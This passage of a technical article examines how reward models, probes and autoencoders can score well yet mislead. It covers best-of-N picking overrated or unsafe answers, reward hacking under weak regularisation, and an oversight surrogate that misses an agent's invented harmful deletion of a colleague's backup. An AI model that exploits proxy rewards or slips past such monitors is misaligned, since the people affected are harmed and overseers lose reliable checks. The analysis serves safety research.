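The second theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with one that gets almost every pair wrong. Training a policy with the accurate model can be arbitrarily slow, because the model may rank every likely answer correctly while giving them nearly equal scores. Training with the inaccurate model can be fast if it scores a single good answer far above the rest, even if it ranks all the others in reverse order. With 1,000 answers, that model would get only 0.2 percent of pairs right.

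The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that separates two kinds of answer does little to help a policy that almost never gives one of them. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be better than another for some starting policies and worse for others, which may be part of why the Llama-based models did so badly with Tulu.

### What the experiments found

Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a large reward model as the true reward so they could measure real progress. They trained five smaller reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs, some from the policy itself and the rest from an existing dataset of other models' answers. A sixth reward model kept the true order of all answers but squeezed their scores together. All the models scored answers on a common overall scale.

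| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall.

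After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These figures come from only a few models, and the negative correlations depend heavily on the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues built to make their point. Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so those models can't show which of the two matters. But they show that accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading, because the model with the lowest accuracy on the dataset had the highest on the policy's answers.

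A second experiment used four public reward models and several language models, and the best reward model depended on the language model. The reward model with the highest variance led to the largest increase in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

Most of these experiments used a training method that subtracts an average score but does not divide by the standard deviation of the scores. GRPO does divide by it, which should cancel the effect of all score differences shrinking by the same factor, but also amplifies noise when the answers are nearly tied.

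### Mistakes that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue that some errors barely affect training and a few even help.

An answer that scores below the policy's current average generally becomes less likely, whatever its exact score. If a reward model reverses the order of two such answers, training will usually make both less likely anyway. Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives also have little effect, at least for a while. This is guaranteed only if the answer's initial probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

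The helpful errors are in the scores of mediocre answers. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and all the others have a reward of −1. The policy's average reward is about −0.82. By the formula for logits, the mediocre answer's logit initially grows 89 times as fast as the best answer's. The policy may then concentrate on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1 prevents this.

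Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a new accuracy measure, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the inferior answers score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

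### When a small average error allows a large regret

A reward model can look accurate on its test data but give its highest score to a terrible answer. This is a more serious problem than slow training, which can be fixed by waiting longer. Fluri and colleagues, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call it an error-regret mismatch, where the learned reward has low average error on the training distribution but a policy that maximises it has high regret.

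A single prompt is enough to show when this can happen. Let ε be the average absolute error over the answers in the data, a* the truly best answer and â the one with the highest learned score. Since the learned reward puts â at least level with a*, the regret is at most the error on a* plus the error on â. If every answer makes up at least a share p of the data, those two errors add up to at most ε/p, so

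regret ≤ ε/p.

With four equally common answers and an average error of 0.01, the regret is at most 0.04. A low enough average error therefore guarantees low regret, provided the data cover every answer.

But the bound is useless for a language model, which has a huge number of possible answers, most of them extremely unlikely. If a terrible answer makes up one billionth of the data, a reward model can overrate it by one point and add only a billionth of a point to the average error. For any fixed average error above zero, there is a data distribution in which some terrible answer is so rare that the reward model can overrate it and still stay within that error. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this result for sequences of decisions.

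An accurate reward model can still produce a poor policy because the distribution of answers changes. The test weights errors by how common each answer was in the data, while optimisation favours whichever answer scores highest, even if that answer was rare. The decision trees trained to imitate a policy had a similar problem when they reached states that the policy rarely visited.

### How best-of-N finds overrated answers

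Best-of-N makes this search easy to calculate. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, give the exact probability of selecting a particular answer when there are no ties. If F is the share of answers that score no higher than this one and F⁻ the share that score lower, the probability is

Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ.

Suppose the true quality of answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Reward model A scores 99.9 percent of answers at their true quality, but it scores the remaining 0.1 percent, which are worthless, just above 1. For this group, F is 1 and F⁻ is 0.999, so best-of-N returns one of them with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

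Reward model B has no such blind spot, but every score is off by a random amount of up to 0.05 in either direction, so it often reverses the order of options whose true scores are nearly equal.

| N | Chance that A selects a worthless answer | Average quality with A | Average quality with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 3.2% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 256 | 23% | 0.77 | 0.99 |
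| 1,024 | 64% | 0.36 | 0.99 |

The two models have almost the same root mean squared error, 0.032 for A and 0.029 for B. A ranks 99.8 percent of random pairs correctly, compared with about 97 percent for B, and A's scores correlate with true quality at 0.994. A would therefore score higher on a pair benchmark, but it is the worse choice at every N above 1 and a very bad one at large N.

The half-gap rule means B can misrank two answers only if their quality differs by less than 0.1, so its mistakes lower the quality of the chosen answer only slightly, however many answers it compares. A's mistakes are rare, but they lower quality by almost its full range, and every additional sample is another chance to draw one.

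Ordinary variation in a reward model's scores can produce overrated answers. Suppose there are equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, with normally distributed scores. The correct ones have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Correct answers score higher on average, but 0.6 percent of the incorrect ones score above 5, compared with 0.003 percent of the correct ones. With enough samples, the highest-scoring answer is almost certain to be incorrect. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-N by comparing the upper tails of the two distributions in this way, and uses the scores alone to estimate when more sampling becomes risky.

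A safety filter doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. In a simulation in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), unsafe answers that pass the filter make up 1 percent of all answers, but their reward scores have a heavier upper tail. As the number of answers sampled (N) increases from 1 to 8,192, the share of selected answers that are unsafe rises from 2.3 percent to 99.96 percent.

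According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), researchers observed this rise and fall in quality with real reward models as early as 2023. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) later gave a theory of it in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Best-of-N can return an answer at most N times as often as the base policy does, so the mean squared error on the selected answer is at most N times the error under the base policy. If ε is now the root mean squared error under the base policy, this adds a term proportional to √N · ε to their regret bound. Another term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the regret grows like √N · ε, up to logarithmic factors.

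### What regularisation changes

Developers usually limit the search with a KL penalty of strength β, which multiplies an answer's odds under the base policy by exp(score advantage / β).

Suppose a bad answer has a base probability of one in a million and scores one point above all the others. Its probability rises to about 2 percent at β = 0.1 and to 99.8 percent at β = 0.05. The penalty can keep the bad answer rare, but a modest reduction in the penalty can make the policy choose it almost every time. Fluri and colleagues likewise conclude that the mismatch can persist under commonly used regularisation.

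Huang and colleagues favour a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster when a policy makes rare answers much more common. The best policy under this penalty gives answer y the probability

π_base(y) · max{0, [r(y) − λ]/β},

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, not exponentially. In the same example with β = 0.05, it is about 21, so the bad answer's probability stays near 0.002 percent.

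The drawback of this protection is that the formula holds back rare answers that deserve their scores as much as overrated ones. Huang and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable. When the base policy rarely gives the best answers, there are problems in which every selection method has substantial regret, even with unlimited sampling.

On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose at first and then fell as N increased. The accuracy of a new selection method built on the chi-squared penalty did not decline.

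In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) address the question for agents that act over many steps. They assume only that the learned reward, or proxy, has a correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. In one of their examples, the average speed of traffic is a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated when people drive normally, but a policy that maximises average speed can make commutes longer.

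If both rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy, their guarantee amounts to

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the situations and actions that the new policy and the base policy encounter. The reasoning is short. The proxy is r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an unrelated error with a variance of 1. A policy with divergence χ² can raise the average of that error by at most √χ², so whatever remains of the proxy gain must be real.

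With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.63. If the proxy gain rises to 3 but the divergence rises to 100, the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees any improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the corresponding penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty.

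Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and a language model. Penalising changes in the situations an agent reaches produced higher true reward than penalising changes in its actions alone, and the chi-squared penalty was less sensitive than the KL penalty to the strength chosen for it. The guarantee still depends on an estimate of r, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

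### Distances between reward functions

One can also compare a reward model with the true reward as a whole instead of testing it on sampled answers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the ordinary distance between their values has the same flaw as value error. Suppose the true rewards of two answers are 1 and 0.98. A model that scores them 0.98 and 1 is very close to the true rewards but always picks the worse answer. A model that scores them 100 and 98 always picks the better one, even though its scores are far from the true rewards.

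EPIC (2020) measures how much two reward functions differ after removing differences that can't affect which policy is best, such as a constant added to every reward. It guarantees a limit on the absolute loss from using the wrong reward, but *STARC* (2023) shows that this guarantee can be weak because the limit is proportional to the overall size of the true reward function. If every reward is near 1,000 and policies differ by only 1 point in total, a loss that is small relative to 1,000 could be the whole difference between the best and worst policies.

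STARC distances also rescale what remains after removing those irrelevant differences. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a distance near 0 means that two rewards order policies in almost the same way, a distance near 1 means that they order them in almost the opposite way, and a distance around 0.5 means that the rewards are roughly unrelated. In the example with two answers, the reversed model has a distance of 1 and the rescaled model has a distance of 0. A STARC distance also gives an upper bound on the worst-case regret.

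These distances are most useful in small problems and in theory. Computing one requires the true reward, which is unavailable whenever a reward model stands in for human judgement. A language model also has far too many possible answers to compare.

### What accuracy benchmarks are good for

Accuracy is easy to measure because it requires only labels for which answer is better. It is also useful for spotting bad reward models. The worst one that Malik and colleagues used for PPO scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 and lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0.

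Accuracy comes close to directly measuring how well a reward model picks the best response in best-of-N. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, since only the order of the scores matters. Model A failed because of the 0.2 percent of pairs it got wrong, which a benchmark of a few thousand examples could easily miss. On RewardBench 2, scores in mathematics were an especially good guide to how well a reward model selected answers to mathematics and coding problems.

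However, the correlation of 0.87 may not hold for stronger language models. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak one to write the answers because stronger models got too many of the 16 right, which left the reward models few wrong answers to distinguish from right ones.

During training, an accurate reward model makes it more likely that a rising score reflects real improvement. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given level of true reward while moving less from the starting policy. How the reward model ranks the answers below the best one also matters, because every sampled answer's score affects the update. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) criticises regret for ignoring this ranking, since a reward model that always finds the best of three answers has zero regret even if it ranks the other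 two wrongly.

For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. Developers can then apply the recipe to their own policy's base model and prompts.

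## Probes that read a value from a network's activations

The surrogates described so far compute their own answers from the input. A probe instead works from a network's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the network processes an input.

A probe with a good score can still be a poor guide to the network's decision. It may read how good a situation is but not which action is better. It may also read information that has little or no effect on the network's choice.

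### How researchers train and score a probe

A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

φ(z) = w·z + b,

where z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained many such probes on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network passes the board through 20 blocks of layers, each with 16,384 activations. It then outputs a probability for every move and a prediction of the game's result.

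The researchers took positions from 100,000 recorded games between people. For each position they computed quantities that players and chess programs use, from whether a queen can be captured to the overall score given by Stockfish 8. They then chose the probe's weights to minimise

mean squared error + λ · (sum of the absolute values of w and b)

on up to 100,000 positions. The second term pushes most weights to zero. This leaves the probe less room to learn complicated patterns of its own, so a good score is more likely to reflect the network's activations. They calculated R-squared on 30,000 other positions.

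Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps, probes on its activations after ten blocks predicted Stockfish's overall score with an R-squared above 0.75. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board, and many concepts were easier to predict from the activations, so the network's computation had made them more accessible. Another control, which trained probes to predict random numbers, is less informative because no probe can predict a random number attached to an unseen position, whatever the network represents.

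The probe's largest errors were partly systematic. In the 12 cases where its score for White most exceeded Stockfish's, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can leave out such captures because its search will find them, but AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them.

### A value for the position but not for the move

An R-squared of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, so the root mean squared error is half the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores had a standard deviation of two pawns, that error would be one pawn, and the best two moves often differ by much less than that. Comparing the probe's outputs for the positions after each legal move would cancel any error common to all of them, but R-squared doesn't show how much of the error is common.

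McGrath and colleagues also built a surrogate that predicts AlphaZero's value output from the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. Its weights settled close to the pieces' textbook values. But most moves capture nothing, so this surrogate gives them all the same value, like the flat surrogate in the four-state example.

Probes on language models can have the same weakness. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates value from the activations of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. Its linear probe had a mean absolute error of 0.124 and a correlation of 0.834 with the target. Probes with hidden layers reduced the error to 0.117 at best, and none had a higher correlation.

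A correlation of this size can come entirely from telling easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. A probe that detects only the type of question, and predicts 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly, has a correlation of 0.8 with the results. But it gives every answer to the same question the same value, so it is useless for choosing between them. It may still be good enough for a critic in reinforcement learning, which often supplies a baseline to subtract from the reward.

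*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe trained directly on the final reward can rely on such fixed features of the question. It instead uses temporal-difference learning, which moves the probe's estimate at each token towards its estimate at the next token, and at the end towards the actual reward of 0 or 1. This encourages the probe to track how the chance of success changes as the answer develops. It doesn't rule out the shortcut, because without discounting, a probe that outputs one constant value per question has no error at any token except the last. The method also follows one answer at a time and does not compare possible next steps.

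A more direct approach is to train a probe to predict the difference Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) between two actions. With ordinary least squares, this produces the same weights as training a probe for each action and subtracting one from the other, because the fitted weights are a linear function of the labels. The benefit is in the scoring, because predicting the level that both actions share doesn't raise R-squared on the differences.

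With a sparsity penalty like McGrath and colleagues', the training target also affects which activations a probe uses. If an activation encodes only a small difference in value between two actions, it may reduce the error of each action's separate probe too little to get a nonzero weight. A probe trained on that difference, rescaled to a normal size, can still use the activation.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, show that comparing differences can change a result considerably. They studied an effect from behavioural economics, in which people take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one. They gave the language model Gemma 3 4B matched pairs of prompts, one with an open gain or loss and the other with a settled one. From 756 pairs, they calculated the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, which gave them a direction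 in the model's activations. Measuring new activations along this direction separated open from settled outcomes.

The model also had to place a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Across all prompts, a reading one standard deviation higher was associated with a bet 84 francs higher. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for the topic, the amount at stake and other features of the prompt, the difference fell to 5 francs, which was indistinguishable from zero. Within matched pairs, changes in the reading and the bet had a correlation of only 0.07, so the original association came from differences between kinds of prompt.

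### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For a control task, they gave every distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

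| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have got much of its accuracy by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer may be ahead on accuracy only because individual words are easier to identify there.

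*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probed model had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't purely measure how well a probe can memorise. Researchers still use it, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probe performance.

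The same idea could be applied to value probes by assigning each question a random value, training a probe on some of the answers and testing it on new answers to the same questions. A high score would show that the probe can succeed just by recognising the question. But even a very selective probe only shows that the information is present, not that it affects what the network does.

### Future moves in Leela's activations

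Leela Chess Zero's networks are good for testing whether a network uses the information a probe can read, because researchers can look for a specific future move in the activations and then interfere with that information. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a version with 109 million parameters and 15 layers, in which each square of the board has its own activations. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

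One probe was trained to predict the third move of the solution, which is the network's next move after the opponent's reply. The probe multiplies the activations on two squares by learned matrices to score how well the squares fit together. Using activations from after layer 12, it was right 92 percent of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15 percent of the time on a copy of the network with random weights.

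To test whether the network used this information, Jenner and colleagues changed a detail of each position, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. This method, called activation patching, measures how much the output depends on the information in those activations.

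In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most important other square had an average effect of 0.55. One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often linked the third move's destination to the first's. Setting that single link to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

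Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play. It does this much more in some positions than in others.

Jenner and colleagues' evidence applies only to complex puzzles that the network got right, so it doesn't show whether the correct future move is also readable when the network chooses the wrong first move. In 83 percent of these puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 percent of the puzzles in the original set. The effects were weaker in the other 17 percent of the complex puzzles.

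### Correct answers that the network does not play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied those failures in the same network. They fed each layer's activations directly into the part of the network that outputs moves, to see which move the network would choose if processing stopped there. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the end. With filters like Jenner and colleagues', they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

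A probe could still identify the correct third move in up to 79 percent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 percent of solved ones. Patching had similar but somewhat smaller effects. The future move therefore raised the probability of the correct first move, but other influences outweighed it. Someone who saw only the probe's accuracy and the patching results would wrongly expect the network to solve these puzzles.

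In 97 percent of forgotten puzzles, the network's own value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose, so reading the difference in value between the two moves would not have predicted its choice. A probe trained on true action values estimates which action is better, which in these puzzles is not the action the network takes. To estimate the action it will take, a probe can be trained on the network's choices instead.

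The same thing happens in other chess networks. Monroe and Chalmers report that AlphaZero's network solved 61.0 percent of puzzles when it played its most probable move and 82.1 percent when it played the move with the best predicted value. For their own largest network, the figures were 93.5 and 97.6 percent. The comparison slightly favours the value output, because evaluating every legal move amounts to a one-move search.

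Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves too strongly. Most forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. They shifted layer 13's activations in a direction that made the network place less weight on the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. Shifts in random directions had much less effect.

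This is strong evidence that the direction affects the chosen move. It is weaker evidence that the shift only restores a suppressed answer, because with the shift the network also solved about a third of the puzzles it had not solved at any layer. At the best shift strength, the network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 it had previously solved.

### Changing what a probe reads

Similar interventions can test any linear probe. To raise its reading by Δ with the smallest possible change to the activations, one adds Δ·w/‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights:

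w·(z + Δ·w/‖w‖²) + b = φ(z) + Δ.

The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the experimenter checks whether the chosen action changes.

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed the activations of π0.5, a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their probe estimated the share of the task's time that remained, which works much like a state value, with an R-squared of 0.95. It also passed a control, because even flexible probes did much worse when the researchers shuffled the labels.

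They first tested the probe by keeping the images the same and changing the instruction, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate". The robot in the recording was then making no progress on the stated task, but the probe's reading was almost unchanged. The probe had probably learned to estimate progress from the images alone. The researchers trained another probe on a different layer, with examples of swapped instructions labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the instruction, but its R-squared was only 0.33, partly because those labels were approximate.

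Bhardwaj and colleagues then shifted the activations in the first probe's layer to raise that probe's estimate of progress by a fifth of the task. The readings of probes on later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the demonstration. They conclude that progress is not steerable, but the experiment supports a narrower claim, that this direction in this layer does not control the actions. Because the change disappeared before it reached the later layers, the experiment couldn't test whether those layers use progress.

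Walsh and Barkett similarly found that the direction between "settled" and "open" in Gemma's activations did not control its bets. They shifted the activations towards "settled" at four strengths and towards "open" at one, and the median change in the bets was zero every time. The average bet rose by about 12 francs with the shift towards "open" and by 7 to 15 francs with the shifts towards "settled". If the direction controlled the bets, opposite shifts should have had opposite effects. When Gemma had to classify the outcomes instead, a shift towards "settled" raised the share it classified as settled from 14 to 20 percent, and the opposite shift lowered it to 12 percent. The direction may therefore have a small effect on how Gemma classifies outcomes but none on how it bets.

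The best direction for reading a quantity may also be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one activation contains a value plus some noise, and another contains only the noise. The best probe has weights of 1 and −1, which cancels the noise. Raising its reading by 1 along this direction adds 0.5 to the first activation and subtracts 0.5 from the second. But a real increase of 1 in the value would add 1 to the first and leave the second unchanged. If the network uses only the first activation, the intervention has half the intended effect. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) similarly reports that, in language models that reason in writing, linear probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct, increasingly well towards the end of the reasoning, but the direction they found may not be the best one for steering.

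Another test, amnesic probing, erases the information a probe can read instead of changing it, then measures how the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that work using this method found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is for the task. The removal has to be complete, since the network may otherwise rely on a remaining copy. It also has to leave unrelated information intact, or the behaviour may change for another reason.

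Both conditions are hard to meet in chess. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so one can't change whether the queen can be captured without changing other facts about the position. They also warn that editing the activations directly may produce combinations that never occur in normal play.

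A network's activations may contain information about the future simply because it helps with the current prediction, so a probe that reads this information has not necessarily found a plan. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which probes language models for coming events in a story, therefore distinguishes whether a probe can read those events from whether steering changes them.

Even an intervention that works can change a move's probability without changing which move the network chooses. A reduction of 1.88 in log odds changes the choice only if the best move was slightly ahead. Reporting how often the choice changes, grouped by the size of the lead, would show whether this effect is limited to near ties.

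### Rebuilding activations with small error

A probe reads one quantity, while a sparse autoencoder approximates all of a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It is usually trained to minimise squared error. A transcoder is similar but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. Researchers call a network with such parts in place of its own a replacement model.

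Small squared error does not guarantee that a network with rebuilt activations will make the same choice. In the final layer of a typical language model, the score of token a is u_a·z, where u_a is a list of weights for that token. (This leaves out a rescaling step.) If the rebuilt activations are off by e, the difference between the scores of tokens a and b changes by

(u_a − u_b)·e.

Squared error weights the error vector e equally in every direction, but only its component along u_a − u_b affects the choice between actions a and b.

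Suppose the activation vector has a length of 100 and the autoencoder loses 1 percent of its squared length, which leaves an error of length 10. If u_a − u_b has a length of 1 and the activation vector has 4,096 entries, an error in a random direction typically changes the score difference by about 0.16, which matters only in near ties. An error that points exactly along u_a − u_b changes it by 10, enough to multiply the odds between the two tokens by about 22,000. In earlier layers, the effect also depends on how the rest of the network transforms the error.

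A common measure of the damage is loss recovered. The loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If L is the original loss, L_rebuilt the loss with rebuilt activations and L_deleted the loss when the activations are set to zero, then

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_rebuilt) / (L_deleted − L).

Suppose the loss is 2.00 with the original activations, 2.16 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and 10.00 with the activations deleted. The autoencoder then recovers 98 percent of the loss added by deletion. Even so, the increase of 0.16 means that the probability of the correct token is typically about 15 percent lower. The percentage also depends on how much deletion raises the loss. If deletion raised it only to 4.00, the same autoencoder would recover 92 percent.

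The share of cases in which the top token stays the same is a form of agreement, so every change of token counts equally, however serious it is. This share also doesn't always change with the loss. If the correct token's probability falls from 90 to 60 percent, the loss rises but the top token stays the same. A fall from 41 to 39 percent barely affects the loss but may change the top token.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* applies these methods to a newer Leela network. It trains replacements for the attention and the feed-forward computation in each layer. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square. The replacements explain more than 60 percent of the variance in the original outputs, and the average length of their errors is less than 30 percent of the average length of the outputs.

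These two figures can both be true only if much of each output is the same in every position. In a layer exactly at both limits, the squared error would be about 9 percent of the squared length but 40 percent of the variance. The variance would then be less than a quarter of the squared length, and the rest would be a constant that contains no information about the position. Including this constant in the measure makes the replacement look more accurate, much as the level of a state value can hide errors in the differences between actions.

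The paper also examines a position in which White can give checkmate in one move. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. Removing a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised the checkmating move's probability to 90.6 percent. Taking the pawn itself off the board raised it to 91.7 percent. This close agreement is good evidence that the feature represents the pawn and that the pawn led the network to rank the capture above the checkmate.

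Other information was harder to remove. Three features in different layers passed on the fact that White's bishop protected the checkmating square. Cutting the link from the bishop's square in all three lowered the probability of checkmate only from 28.8 to 23.4 percent. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7 percent, but this reverses the features' effect rather than just removing the information, and it may create activations that never arise in a real game.

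These experiments keep the original network running and change only the chosen features, so the results don't depend on how well the replacement layers rebuild everything else. For the same reason, the experiments don't show whether a network made entirely of replacement layers would play the same moves. Testing that would require running such a network on many positions, counting how often its top move differs from the original's, and measuring how much each different move lowers the chance of winning.

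## Oversight: predicting an agent's choices and raising alarms

An overseer can use a surrogate to replace an AI system, to predict what the system will do, or to raise an alarm when the system seems to be doing something harmful. The same mistake can be serious in one use and harmless in another.

If the surrogate replaces the system, its choices take effect, so regret is the natural measure. A replacement can disagree with the original often and still perform better. For example, Dmitruka and Freivalds' decision tree for a power grid outperformed the teacher it was trained to imitate.

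If the teacher stays in control and the overseer uses the tree to predict the teacher's next action, the tree's better decisions don't help, and more than a fifth of its predictions are wrong. For prediction, the overseer needs high agreement in the states the system actually reaches. The chess puzzles that Leela's network failed are a similar case, because its value output usually favoured the correct move, but the network played a different one.

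An alarm only has to make a yes-or-no classification, such as whether a request is part of a cyberattack. Its quality depends on how many harmful and how many harmless cases it flags at the score threshold that triggers it.

### A near tie for the agent but not for the overseer

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent running out of disk space values deleting a colleague's backup at 100.0 and compressing its own files at 99.9. Deleting scores higher because it is slightly faster and the agent's reward does not include the colleague's lost work, which the overseer counts as a loss of 50.

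Suppose an agent values deleting its files at 100 and compressing them at 99.9, so it deletes them. A surrogate values deleting at 99.94 and compressing at 99.96. Both values are within 0.06 of the agent's, but the surrogate wrongly predicts that the agent will compress the files. By the agent's values, the regret of compressing is 0.1. The overseer trusts the prediction, doesn't step in, and misses a harm of 50 from the deletion, which is 500 times the regret.

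If the surrogate had been in control, the same error would have helped. The surrogate would have compressed the files and left the backup intact, losing 0.1 by the agent's values.

Earlier results found that mistakes between nearly tied actions caused little loss because they measured loss by the teacher's values, which the surrogate approximates. The overseer's loss depends on the overseer's values, which the surrogate was not built to match. Unless the surrogate's errors are below 0.05, which here guarantees the right prediction, their size does not limit how much harm the overseer can miss.

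The underlying problem is an old concern in AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an agent whose objective covers only one aspect of its environment may cause major disruption elsewhere for "even a tiny advantage" in its task. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward includes only some of them. It identifies conditions under which optimising any such fixed reward eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off.

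Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, accordingly define alignment by the human's values. A policy π is ε-value aligned if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where the human's reward determines both values. They also consider exact ties. If several policies are optimal under a robot's reward, the robot is aligned only if all of them are also optimal under the human's. A robot with a reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case. Every policy has zero regret by its own values, so those values say nothing about what it will do or whom it will hurt.

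### Checking whether near ties are harmless

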